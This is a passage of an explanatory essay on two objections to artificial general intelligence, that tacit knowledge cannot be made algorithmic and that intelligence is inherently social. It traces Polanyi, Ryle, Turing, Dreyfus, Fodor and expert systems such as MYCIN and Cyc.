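# Can Tacit Human Knowledge Be Turned into Algorithms, and Does General Intelligence Need Many Interacting AI Systems?

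## The two objections and what each would have to show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most or all intellectual tasks. Researchers and philosophers have long disputed whether it can be built, and two of the objections start from facts about people rather than computers. The first is that much human knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it but cannot fully put it into words, so nobody can turn it into an algorithm. The second is that general intelligence arises from social interaction, so no single system could have it. Both also appear in arguments about risk. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a critical survey of the reasons people give for not worrying about dangerous AI, lists the beliefs that only humans can have tacit knowledge and that intelligence is inseparable from socialisation, which means learning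 a group's language, norms and judgements by living or working in it.

In its short form, each objection combines several claims that sound like one. These range from modest to very strong, and evidence for a modest claim does little to support a strong one.

### Recognising a face

Most people can pick out a friend at a glance, in poor light or after ten years apart, but if asked how, they can mention only a few features, such as brown eyes or a longish nose. Polanyi (1962) pointed out in *Tacit Knowing* that such a description would usually fit millions of other people. The British police of his day had a file of 550 slides showing different eyes, lips, chins and other features, which a witness could combine into a likeness of a suspect. Even then, the picture was only one clue among others. Knowledge like the witness's, which a person has but cannot put into words, is tacit knowledge,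 which some writers call implicit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that someone has stated in words, formulas or other symbols, such as the friend's address.

An algorithm is a finite set of exact steps that a computer can carry out. Long division is one example and a neural network is another, though people often take "algorithm" to mean rules that somebody wrote. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts. To make a network that recognises faces, engineers collect photographs and label each with a name. The network converts the brightness of the pixels into a guess through layers of simple arithmetic. The training procedure compares the guess with the label and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After enough photographs, the guesses are mostly right.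 The finished network is a fixed series of calculations, and therefore an algorithm, even though no engineer wrote down how to tell one face from another.

To algorithmise a piece of knowledge is to write or train a program that does what a person with that knowledge does. This definition concerns only performance, and whether the program also has tacit knowledge depends on what "having" it means. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models (neural networks trained to predict text) can have it in a sense that concerns their internal causal structure.

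*Agentic AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) defines an agent broadly, as an autonomous entity that acts appropriately in response to what it senses. In current AI the word mostly means a system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools or messages. A program that only names the person in a photograph is not an agent in this usual sense. An agent labelling a family's photo collection might run that program, check dates against a calendar and message another agent about the faces it could not identify.

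The definition of AGI also affects the argument. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a system that can perform any task people routinely perform, which is broader than "most or all intellectual tasks". Read literally, this definition includes riding a bicycle, so a critic who adopts it can appeal to bodily skills as well as intellectual ones.

### The objection from tacit knowledge

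Set out in steps, the first objection runs as follows.

1. To match people across most intellectual tasks, a system needs to do what people's knowledge enables them to do.
2. An important part of that knowledge is tacit.
3. Nobody can turn tacit knowledge into an algorithm.
4. A computer can only carry out algorithms.
5. Therefore no computer can match people across most intellectual tasks, and AGI is impossible.

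The doubtful step is premise 3. Fjelland (2020), in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*, gives the reasoning of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus in brief: part of human knowledge is tacit, and therefore nobody can articulate it and put it in a computer program. That "therefore" runs together three claims:

- People cannot state the knowledge.
- No program could reproduce what the knowledge lets people do.
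- No program could learn to do it from data.

What people can state depends on how well they can observe and describe their own workings, so it settles very little about what a program can do. People digested food for thousands of years before chemists worked out how. Similarly, Polanyi wrote that it may be possible to find out how a cyclist keeps balance; his point was that the cyclist can ride without having found out. An observer might therefore one day describe a skill that the person who has it cannot describe. Training might also produce a program that performs the skill without anyone learning to describe it.

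Face recognition is a counterexample to the inference from "people cannot state it" to "no program could do it". Fjelland, who believes that AGI is impossible, concedes that a neural network can learn to identify a face or a cat without anyone first formulating the criteria. The inference needs an extra premise, that a program can contain only what somebody has stated. This is true of symbolic AI, which consists of facts and rules that people write down, but false of trained networks.

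The claim that no program could reproduce a skill therefore needs its own argument, and taken literally it is extremely strong. A grey photograph 100 pixels wide and 100 high, with 256 possible shades for each pixel, can take 256^10,000 forms. That number has more than 24,000 digits, but it is finite. A table listing every such photograph with the name a particular person would give it would count as an algorithm, although no one could build or store it. A critic must therefore argue either that no program of practicable size could reproduce the skill, or that the skill does not consist of giving answers to a fixed range of inputs. Some critics offer mathematical arguments. In *LLMs and practical knowledge*, Smith says that the book he wrote with Jobst Landgrebe shows AGI "will for mathematical reasons never be achieved", and Fjelland cites two books in which the mathematician Roger Penrose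 argues that human thinking is basically not algorithmic. These arguments depend on whether their mathematics is correct, and people's difficulty in describing their own skills does not strengthen them.

A program may also exist and still be beyond the reach of training. Encryption is the familiar case: a short program with the right key decodes the message, but studying scrambled messages will not, in any practicable time, yield the key to a good cipher. The so-called Ingenia Theorem makes a claim of this kind about human behaviour. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), which disputes it, sets out the problem behind the theorem. A learner can draw examples of situations paired with behaviours. It must find an algorithm, with a description no longer than some limit *K*, that picks an acceptable behaviour in a situation *s* with probability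 at least

|B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of those acceptable in *s*, so the fraction is the success rate of a random guess. The margin ε(n) may be small, but as the problem size *n* grows it must not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n. The learner need only succeed with a probability that meets the same condition. By the theorem, even this modest task is intractable, meaning the computing it requires grows too fast for any real machine.

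Even if the proof is sound, it does not rule out that a suitable algorithm exists. It also concerns learning in general, and some sets of examples are far harder to learn from than others. A critic who wants to apply the result to faces or conversation has to show that examples of these are among the hard ones.

Each of the three claims needs different evidence. Experts' failure to write down what they do supports the claim that people cannot state the knowledge, and a complete set of instructions would refute it. One working program, however it was made, refutes the claim that no program could reproduce the skill. Decades of failed attempts support that claim only weakly, since the computers may have been too slow or the methods poor. A working program produced by training also refutes the claim that a program could not learn the skill, but a program written by hand is no evidence of what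 training can do. To support the claim about learning, a critic could point to a proof that covers the skill in question, or to performance that levels off well below the human standard however much data and computing engineers supply.

"Working" has to mean more than a good score on one test. Fjelland describes a network that a University of Washington team trained to tell huskies from wolves. Most of the wolf photographs showed snow, and the network had learned to detect snow. Only tests under changed conditions can show whether a program has the skill or is relying on a shortcut.

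The objection succeeds if even one kind of tacit knowledge is both necessary for general intelligence and out of reach of every program. A program that recognises faces therefore rules out only one candidate, and a critic can name another. Fjelland names the knowledge that comes from growing up, belonging to a culture and acting in the world, which he thinks computers lack.

### The objection from social life

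The second objection can take this form:

1. Human general intelligence arises from interaction among people.
2. What arises from interaction among many belongs to the group and not to any one member.
3. The same is true of machines.
4. An AGI, as people usually imagine it, would be a single system.
5. Therefore no single system could have general intelligence.

"Arises from" is ambiguous here. It can refer to how a mind develops, what intelligence is, how engineers will probably build it, or which other agents a machine has to interact with. Each reading gives a different objection, and most of these objections do not lead to the conclusion in step 5.

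A mind may need a social history to develop. Children learn language from other people, along with much of what they later do with it. But an adult stranded alone on an island can still plan, reason and invent. Her intelligence depends on her past contact with other people, and a machine with the right past could likewise work alone. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes the training material of language models as the accumulated output of human social cognition. If training on that output counts as a social history, a single model already has one at second hand. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy think engineers could probably program or simulate socialisation directly.

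Evans and colleagues make a stronger claim, that human intelligence is by nature "a collective property, not an individual one". They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who ran a system of grain accounts without understanding what it did for the economy. They argue that the system was functionally more intelligent than he was. On this view, the woman on the island is relying on something that belongs to her society. Of the four versions, only this one supports step 5 as it stands. But they also report that reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer, produce debates between several viewpoints inside a single run of text. If that kind of interaction is enough, intelligence may need many perspectives and still fit inside one system. The claim also becomes circular, and impossible to test, if we call every system a society once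 it has proved capable.

Tomašev and colleagues argue from cost. The most advanced models are too expensive for the great majority of tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough, and demand grows for specialised agents and for software that routes work among them. General ability might therefore appear first in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. They call this possibility patchwork AGI. It is a forecast about engineering and markets, and it could hold even if someone built a single general system later or at greater expense.

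Finally, a machine may have to join human society, as in Fjelland's requirement that computers "grow up, belong to a culture, and act in the world." A single machine living among people would satisfy this requirement. Interaction among machines alone would not be enough, however many there were.

| Version | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A mind needs a social history | Systems that learn without human language or company stay narrow, and social training broadens them | A system with no social training, direct or through text, shows general ability |
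| Intelligence is by nature a property of groups | Groups of models succeed across many fields where any single model fails, given the same total computing | One model working alone does as well as the groups |
| Many systems are the likeliest or cheapest route | Networks of specialised agents reach general ability first, or at lower cost | A single system gets there first, or does the same work for less |
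| A machine must join human society | Machines that have only read about a group fail tests that its members pass, and taking part closes the gap | Members cannot tell a machine that has only read about them from one of their own |

The condition about equal computing matters because ten copies of a model do ten times as much work as one, and a group may win for that reason alone. Tomašev and colleagues propose that observers could recognise a patchwork AGI if the network routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, over a broad enough range of fields. Such a finding would show that the group had general ability that its members lacked, but it would leave open whether some other single system could have that ability.

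### Where the two objections meet

One person can recognise a neighbour's face alone, but knowing whether to greet that neighbour at a funeral, and how warmly, depends on what people in that place currently find proper. No individual decides these norms, which change over time, and newcomers usually learn them by being there. The sociologist Harry Collins calls this collective tacit knowledge. In an example from science, described in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), Collins and Thorne argue that scientists judge which papers to take seriously using knowledge that forms in the spoken discussions of small, closed groups of experts, which language models cannot currently access.

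If some of the knowledge that general intelligence requires exists only in the life of a community, and taking part is the only way to acquire it, then a machine must take part. This turns the objection from tacit knowledge into the version of the social objection in which a machine has to join human society, but it gives no reason to think that many machines are necessary. The objection also depends on how much of a community's life is written down. Collins and Thorne hold that much of the apparent progress of language models reflects people writing down and formalising what they used to settle by talking. A critic who relies on collective knowledge therefore has to show that some of it would be lost however much the community wrote down, and that a system without that part would fall short of general intelligence.

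## 1945 to 1972: knowledge that people cannot put into words

The first philosophers to argue that skill is more than stated knowledge were writing about people, not computers. In a London lecture in November 1945, when hardly any computers existed, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued against the view that acting intelligently means first considering some truth or rule and then acting on it. Michael Polanyi later made a similar argument about scientists and craftsmen, and Hubert Dreyfus used it against AI in the 1960s.

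### Ryle's regress

Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, asked what truths a clever chess player knows that would be news to a stupid one. The clever player could pass on every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. His opponent might learn them all by heart, recite them on demand and still play badly, because he would not see which maxim suited the position or how to use it. Ryle concluded that nobody acquires know-how just by piling up facts. His main argument for this is a regress:

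1. Suppose that an act is intelligent only if the person first considers a rule for doing it.
2. Considering a rule is itself something people do well or badly. A chess player can call to mind a maxim that fits the position or one that is useless there.
3. So to consider the rule intelligently, the person must first consider another rule, about choosing and applying rules.
4. Considering that rule also takes intelligence, so it needs a further rule before it, and so on without end.
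5. Nobody could then ever begin an intelligent act. But people do act intelligently, so the supposition is false.

Ryle compared this to a world where nobody has any money, so nobody can get a loan. *Acting Automatically* (Hertzberg, 2023) gives a more everyday example. Someone following written instructions must already know what a screw is and how to use a screwdriver. If that knowledge also consisted of instructions, using them would take more instructions, and so on, so some skills must work without instructions.

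Ryle wrote that it is always possible in principle, if not in practice, to state why a skilled person tends to succeed. Aristotle extracted principles from the way people already argued, and Mrs Beeton, the Victorian cookery writer, did the same for cooking. Ryle wrote that "Rules, like birds, must live before they can be stuffed." He also wrote that experts in subjects such as mathematics and tactics "cannot tell us what they know" and can only show it. This is compatible with his first claim if an observer can describe what the expert cannot, and if reading the description does not make the reader an expert.

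Most philosophers accepted Ryle's distinction for more than fifty years. Then Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, argued that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. As *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* summarizes their view, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride, and knows this "under a practical mode of presentation". The quoted phrase means roughly that she thinks of that way of riding as someone who could do it would.

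They answer the regress, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, by arguing that only intentional acts draw on know-how. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses his knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy man who trips does not. A driver who brakes at a red light uses her knowledge that the light is red without setting out to consider that fact. If considering a truth need not be an intentional act, it needs no know-how, and the regress stops.

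This defeats the regress as set out above, but Brian Weatherson has since revived it in a different form. A driver who remembers to check her blind spot has done something intelligent, although she did not intend to remember. If applying the right piece of knowledge can be intelligent without being intentional, it may still require know-how, and the regress can start again.

Stanley and Williamson have more trouble with Ryle's chess example. Suppose a swimming instructor points at a swimmer and says, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The pupil correctly believes this, but she would still drown. On their view, she lacks the practical mode of presentation, but critics complain that nobody has explained what that is without assuming know-how. Glick argues in *Practical modes of presentation* (2015) that the idea cannot solve the problem. Carlotta Pavese, who defends the idea, compares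 a practical mode of presentation to a computer program, which breaks a task into parts so small that the system can already carry out each of them.

If Pavese is right, know-how already has the form of a program, which would suit AI researchers. But they do not need her to be right, because Ryle's regress threatens only a system that must consult a rule before every step. A computer's processor adds two numbers because of how its circuits are wired, without consulting an instruction about how to add. Computers therefore act in accordance with rules without first considering them, as Ryle said some things must. He would not have called them intelligent for that. He distinguished a seal drilled to do tricks from a soldier trained to read maps, who can recognise and correct his own mistakes.

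### Rules that do not apply themselves

Ryle also borrowed a puzzle from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands the premises of an argument and its conclusion, but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds the statement that if the premises are true, then the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this too, but still does not see that the conclusion follows. More such statements will not help, because he lacks the ability to infer one statement from others.

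Ludwig Wittgenstein went further in his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). In his example, a pupil learns to continue a series by adding 2. He gets every number right up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, he replies that he went on in the same way. Everything he had seen fits both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that". The teacher can explain what "add 2" means, but the pupil can interpret the explanation in an unexpected way too, so a rule alone cannot determine how it should be applied. Wittgenstein thought that the explanations end in training: "I have been trained to react to this sign in a particular way" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*).

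Carroll's puzzle has a practical solution in a machine. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described it in passing in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which proposed judging machines by whether they can pass for human in conversation. He imagined a machine that stores statements such as "Everything that teacher says is true" and "Teacher says 'Do your homework now'". From these it derives the command "Do your homework now". Its engineers have built it to carry out a command automatically once the command counts as well established. Unlike Carroll's pupil, the machine needs no further statement telling it to obey.

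Wittgenstein's example raises a separate difficulty about what makes an answer correct. A machine wired to print 1004 after 1000 would be working as designed, and its answer would be wrong only because people who use the words "add 2" go on to 1002. An engineer can still build a machine that prints 1002, but the standard it has to meet is set by what people do. This matters more where their practice is less settled than it is in arithmetic.

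### Turing and the traffic lights

Turing also discussed an objection close to the one from tacit knowledge, which he called the argument from informality of behaviour. Drivers follow one rule to stop at a red light and another to go at a green one, but these rules conflict if a fault makes both lights appear together. Stopping is perhaps safest, but this may cause trouble later. Turing agreed that nobody can write rules for every eventuality, even for traffic lights. From this, the objector argues roughly that anyone who lived entirely by fixed rules would be a mere machine, that nobody has a complete set of such rules, and that people are therefore not machines.

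As stated, this argument is a fallacy, because a man might be some sort of machine without having any such rules. Turing suspected that it persuades people because they confuse rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. He used "rules of conduct" for precepts such as "Stop if you see red lights", which a person can be conscious of and act on, and "laws of behaviour" for laws of nature as they apply to a human body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". The argument is valid if it is about laws of behaviour, because anything without such laws would not be a machine, but the objector then has to show that there are no such laws. We look for laws of nature by observation, and Turing knew of no circumstances in which we could say that we had searched enough and there were none.

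To show how little a failed search for rules proves, Turing described a small program he had set up on the computer at Manchester. It used only 1,000 units of storage and returned one sixteen-figure number within two seconds of being given another. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the result for an untried number. Collecting every output would take more than 600 million years, because there are about ten million billion such numbers and each would take two seconds. Someone who studied the outputs and found no pattern might wrongly conclude that the machine followed no rule.

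The example works like a good cipher, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to train a program on human behaviour. But not all human skills can be so opaque. Apprentices learn skills by watching and practising, so the behaviour of skilled people must contain enough information to learn from, at least for a learner with a human brain and body.

Turing expected training to be necessary. He estimated that sixty programmers working for fifty years might write a program that could hold a convincing conversation, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket", but he wanted a quicker method. He suggested writing a simpler program, like a child's mind, and educating it, partly with reward signals that made it more likely to repeat what it had just done. He had taught one such machine a few things, but admitted that his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

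### Polanyi's bicycle

Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, summed up his view in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known example, besides recognizing faces, is riding a bicycle, which comes from his earlier book *Personal Knowledge* (1958). A cyclist who begins to fall to the right turns the handlebars to the right. The bicycle then curves to the right, which pushes the rider back towards upright.

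How sharp does the curve have to be? When a bicycle leans at an angle θ from the vertical, gravity tips it over with an effect proportional to *g*·tan θ, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. Riding at speed *v* round a circle of radius *r* pushes it upright with an effect proportional to *v*²/*r*. In a steady turn the two are equal, so

curvature = 1/*r* = *g*·tan θ / *v*²

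A cyclist who leans by 5° (tangent about 0.087) at 5 metres per second, an ordinary town speed, has to follow a circle with a radius of about 29 metres. At half that speed, the same lean requires four times the curvature, so the radius is about 7 metres. Cyclists therefore have to swing the handlebars about at low speed but hardly move them at high speed.

Every competent cyclist conforms to this formula, though hardly any have heard of it. Learning it would not help a beginner, because she cannot judge her lean to the nearest degree or calculate a tangent while falling. Even if she knew the answer, she would not know how hard to push with each arm.

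A machine has none of these difficulties. Sensors can measure the lean and the speed, a processor can work out the curvature in far less than a thousandth of a second, and a motor can turn the front wheel. If the wheels touch the ground a metre apart, the front wheel has to turn roughly 2° for the 29-metre circle and 8° for the 7-metre one. Steering slightly more sharply than the formula requires brings the bicycle upright again. An engineer would have to allow for much that the formula omits, such as motor delays and slipping tyres, but these are also physics problems. The bicycle shows that a formula can be useless for teaching a person, but it is a strange choice of evidence against machines, because somebody has already found the formula for balancing.

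Polanyi may not have meant it as such evidence. In *Personal Knowledge* he wrote that a skilled performer observes rules "which are not known as such to the person following them", which implies that the rules exist. But he also called such rules unspecifiable. *Tacit Knowledge*, a guide from the London School of Economics, gives that word a weak reading, that people can use the rules without specifying them, and a strong one, that nobody could ever specify them. The guide concludes that Polanyi wanted both, the strong reading to impress and the weak one to fall back on.

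Only the strong reading is a threat to AI, and his examples do not support it. He said that an art that goes unused for a generation is lost altogether, because it passes only from master to apprentice. That may be true of many crafts, but it shows only that nobody had written down enough.

### Dreyfus and the stagnation of AI

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said that there were already machines "that think, that learn and that create". He predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music of real aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Dreyfus (1965) compared these predictions with the results and found that early success had been followed everywhere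 by unexpected difficulty. Translation was the worst case. Engineers had built a mechanical dictionary by 1954, and over the next ten years five government agencies spent about 16 million dollars on machine translation without getting anything close to good translations.

Dreyfus believed that these failures had a common cause. People, he argued, process information in three ways that no digital computer could imitate:

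- They have a "fringe consciousness", a marginal awareness of many things that guides their attention without their examining each one.
- They can tell what is essential to a problem from what is accidental.
- They tolerate ambiguity, using the context to understand a sentence well enough without listing every possible meaning.

He sorted intelligent activities into four areas and held that only two of them did not require these abilities. He argued that "significant developments" in the other two would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, whose only existing prototype was the human brain.

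One of Dreyfus's arguments concerns betting on horses. A gambler usually goes by form, but sometimes another factor decides the race, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or a fight the jockey has just had with the owner. Dreyfus argued that a machine cannot check an endless list of such factors, and that if it leaves some out, it will sometimes do worse than an intelligent human. The mathematician Seymour Papert, who worked on AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), replied that the same is true of any human who is not superhumanly well informed. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, accused Dreyfus of comparing real machines with people who never miss anything. The reply is fair but incomplete, because a gambler who hears about the fight sees at once that it matters, and Papert had no program that could do that.

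### What Dreyfus said about chess

In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Later accounts often turn this into a prediction that a computer would never play chess, but he was describing the programs of the time. He had some grounds for the claim, because in October 1960 the program that Simon had written with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Before Dreyfus's next article on the subject appeared, in September 1967, Papert arranged for him to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost. A computing newsletter printed the game with his 1965 sentence as its only comment. Dreyfus protested that he was being misquoted, since he had stated a fact and made no prediction.

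Dreyfus was right about the sentence, but the rest of his paper commits him to more. He put draughts (checkers in America) in an area where programs can succeed, and chess and Go in another, the "complex-formal" systems, which nobody can in practice deal with by listing every possibility. Papert read Dreyfus as saying that complex-formal systems were one of the two areas closed to digital computers. On that reading, Dreyfus did predict that there would be no significant progress in chess without a new kind of machine.

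Papert replied that chess and draughts differ only in degree. He put the average number of legal moves at about 30 in chess and 7 in draughts, so a program that looks *n* moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, has to consider about 30^*n* sequences in chess and 7^*n* in draughts. For six moves that makes 729 million in chess and about 118,000 in draughts, though draughts reaches 282 million at ten moves. A faster computer or a better way of discarding poor moves can make up this kind of difference.

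He complained more broadly that whenever one method failed, Dreyfus concluded that the problem had no solution. Dreyfus also judged all possible computers by the small machines of the 1950s, without asking what a computer with a thousand or a million times their capacity might do. And he relied on introspection. Playing chess does not feel like running through a list of moves, but that feeling is weak evidence of how the brain does it and no evidence of how a machine must. The draughts program of Arthur Samuel, an American engineer, beat a former champion of Connecticut without any attempt to imitate human thought. Dreyfus's own paper contains a similar case. Newell, Shaw and Simon's program for logic, which used rules of thumb modelled on human reasoning, proved 38 of the 52 theorems they gave it. Hao Wang's program used no such rules and proved all 52 in under five minutes.

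Dreyfus was right about the timetable. No computer was world champion in 1967, and IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov in a match until 1997. He was wrong about the barrier, because Deep Blue was a digital computer that won largely by examining enormous numbers of positions. But chess is a poor guide to his other examples, because its rules are fixed and every relevant fact is on the board, whereas a translator may need to know almost anything.

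### The four assumptions

In 1972 Dreyfus expanded his critique into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*, which identified four assumptions behind AI researchers' optimism. In his view, the researchers treated these assumptions as axioms when they were hypotheses that needed testing. The objection from tacit knowledge applies to some of them more than others.

| Assumption | Content | Does the objection from tacit knowledge attack it? |
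|---|---|---|
| Biological | The brain works in discrete steps, with something like on/off switches | No. People might be unable to describe their skills whatever their neurons do |
| Psychological | The mind works on pieces of information by following formal rules | Yes. Skilled people are not aware of following any |
| Epistemological | It is possible to express all knowledge in formal terms | Yes, directly |
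| Ontological | The world consists of independent facts, each of which a symbol can represent | Indirectly. If the importance of a fact depends on everything around it, no list of facts is enough |

The biological assumption had few defenders left by the early 1970s, and AI does not need it. Turing pointed out in 1950 that a digital computer can imitate a machine that works continuously. Such a machine might give a slightly different answer each time it is asked for the value of π. A digital computer could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with suitable probabilities, and a questioner would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

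AI can also do without the psychological assumption, as Papert's examples show. Even if a cyclist uses no rules, consciously or unconsciously, the formula for the curve still describes what keeps her upright, and a machine can use it. The epistemological assumption is therefore the important one, and Turing's distinction shows that it has two possible meanings. It may mean that people could write down everything they know as facts and rules to reason with. Symbolic AI depended on this claim, and Dreyfus gave good reasons to doubt it. Or it may mean only that some formal description, perhaps one that nobody would recognise as knowledge, is enough to produce the same behaviour. The failures of the 1960s are very weak evidence against this second claim.

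### Procedures that their owners cannot state

Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher of mind, also defended the psychological assumption. In *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge* (1968), he granted that a person can know how to do something without being able to say how. But he argued that nobody can know how to do something "unless there is an answer to the question" of how one does it. Most adults can tie a shoelace but would struggle to explain the movements, even though their nervous system produces particular movements in a particular order. Fodor thought that the nervous system runs a procedure, much as a computer does, and that the person need not have access to it. The procedure ultimately consists of operations so elementary that the nervous system can perform them without further instructions, so Ryle's regress does not arise.

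Ryle had already objected that saying a skilled person knows the rules "implicitly" is an evasion, because someone might have all that knowledge and still apply it foolishly. The supplement to the *Stanford Encyclopedia*'s article on Ryle takes his side, arguing that if a hidden mechanism applies the rules, its success remains a mystery, and one may wonder whether the subject is still thinking, which people do well or badly, or doing something more like digesting. That is a reasonable doubt about the word "thinking", but it does not count against the procedure, since a mechanism can apply a rule reliably without understanding it.

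Fodor's own argument has a weaker step, because a successful simulation would not prove that people work the same way as the machine. As the LSE guide reconstructs it, he supposed that a machine could simulate a person's behaviour as well as possible, then reasoned that like effects have like causes, so if the machine produces the behaviour by running a program, the person does too. A clockwork watch and a quartz watch both tell the time, but taking one apart would reveal little about how the other works.

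This hardly matters to whether AGI is possible. Fodor needed the machine's program to match the one in the head because he wanted to explain human minds, but an engineer needs only a program that does the job. In 1968, nobody had a program that could follow a conversation or pick a friend out of a crowd, and knowing that the nervous system must contain a procedure for these tasks didn't help anyone write it. In the 1970s, many programmers tried to find procedures by asking experts.

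## 1973 to 2010: expert systems and the kinds of tacit knowledge

Programs built from these interviews became known as expert systems. They give the advice a specialist would give, using rules that a programmer has collected from specialists. If their advice is as good as the specialists', then at least that part of the specialists' knowledge could be put into words.

### From interview to rule

The method varied little between projects. A programmer called a knowledge engineer went through old cases with an expert and asked what had led to each decision. The engineer wrote the answers as if-then rules and tested them on more cases. When the program went wrong, the expert explained what the rules had left out, and the engineer changed them. A separate part of the program, the inference engine, chained the rules together, so that the conclusion of one could satisfy a condition of another.

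MYCIN, which doctors and computer scientists at Stanford University developed in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. Doctors often have to start treatment before the laboratory has identified the microbe, so MYCIN's rules dealt in degrees of evidence. Here is an invented rule in MYCIN's style, using a clue that the real program took into account:

IF the patient has meningitis
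AND the headache began at least a week before admission to hospital
THEN there is some evidence (0.4) that the cause is tuberculosis

The number is a certainty factor, on a scale from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true). MYCIN worked backwards from the question it had to answer. To decide whether the cause was tuberculosis, it found every rule with a conclusion about tuberculosis, then tried to establish the conditions of each, either by running other rules or by asking the doctor at the keyboard. Suppose a second rule gives 0.5 for tuberculosis if the patient has lived with someone who had it. When two rules supported the same conclusion, the second closed part of the gap that the first had left:

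combined certainty = 0.4 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.7

A further rule could then add a drug against tuberculosis to the prescription. A doctor who doubted the advice could ask for a justification.

The team also hoped to collect more knowledge than any one doctor had. In a grant application, Cohen, a physician on the project, argued that each expert might supply only some of the rules, but many experts together could produce a unique reference source on accepted practice.

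### MYCIN against the specialists

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with doctors. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment each patient had actually received was included as a tenth prescription. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions, in random order and a standard format, without knowing that a computer had produced any of them.

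| Source of the prescriptions | Acceptable, out of 80 ratings | Cases where most judges accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable microbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Junior doctor | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

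The five specialists averaged 55.5%. MYCIN's 65% partly reflects disagreement among the judges. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as four of the judges would have done, but the other four marked it down because they wanted a second drug too. MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, and the study covered only ten cases. This is enough to show that MYCIN was about as good as the specialists, but too little to show that it was better than them.

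That is still strong evidence against the view that medical judgement cannot be put into rules. But MYCIN could not have made the records it worked from. Somebody had already examined each patient, noticed such things as purple spots on the skin, and decided that they were worth writing down. MYCIN could cope with gaps in these records. Yu and colleagues pointed out that it would have treated the patient with the spots for the right disease even if the doctors had missed them, because the patient's age and spinal fluid indicated the same disease.

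### The bottleneck

MYCIN never went into routine use in hospitals, but companies built many systems like it in the 1980s. The slow part was getting the rules out of the experts, which Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Experts leave out what seems obvious to them or recite textbook rules they do not follow, and two experts may give conflicting rules. Some have forgotten how they came to work as they do. Livny, a scientist whom Zimmer (2026) interviewed for the *New York Times*, said that very good laboratory workers "don't remember the 20 times they did something another way and it failed." Some researchers came to think that the expert and the engineer usually compose a rule together during the interview, rather than retrieving one already stored in the expert's memory.

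The programs also failed abruptly when a case strayed outside the subject of the interviews. In 1984 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, pointed out that if a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the gut, it would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The antibiotic would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient might have died of cholera long before, and MYCIN had no rules about dying, only about bacteria and drugs. A doctor would know better, so this did little harm in practice, but it shows how much the program left to the doctor.

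An engineer can always fix a gap like this by adding another rule. A program for treating meningitis eventually needs almost no new rules, because the lists of likely microbes, drugs and tests are short. There are no such lists for running a household or following a conversation, and each new rule has exceptions that need rules of their own.

### Cyc

Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, thought the solution was to write down common sense once, so that every program could use it, and he began the Cyc project in 1984 to do this. His staff wrote statements in a formal language based on logic, and an inference engine derived further statements from them. For example, it could derive "every tree eventually dies" from "every tree is a plant" and "every plant eventually dies". Lenat expected that Cyc would one day contain enough knowledge to read ordinary text and learn the rest by itself.

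In Cyc, one general rule could replace millions of separate statements. There are almost 50 million pairs among 10,000 groups of living things, so writing a statement for each pair ("no mouse is a moose") would have been impractical. Cyc needed only the family tree of the groups and one rule: if neither of two groups is known to include the other, nothing belongs to both. The developers also sorted statements into contexts, because a statement such as "vampires exist" is true in *Dracula* but not in zoology.

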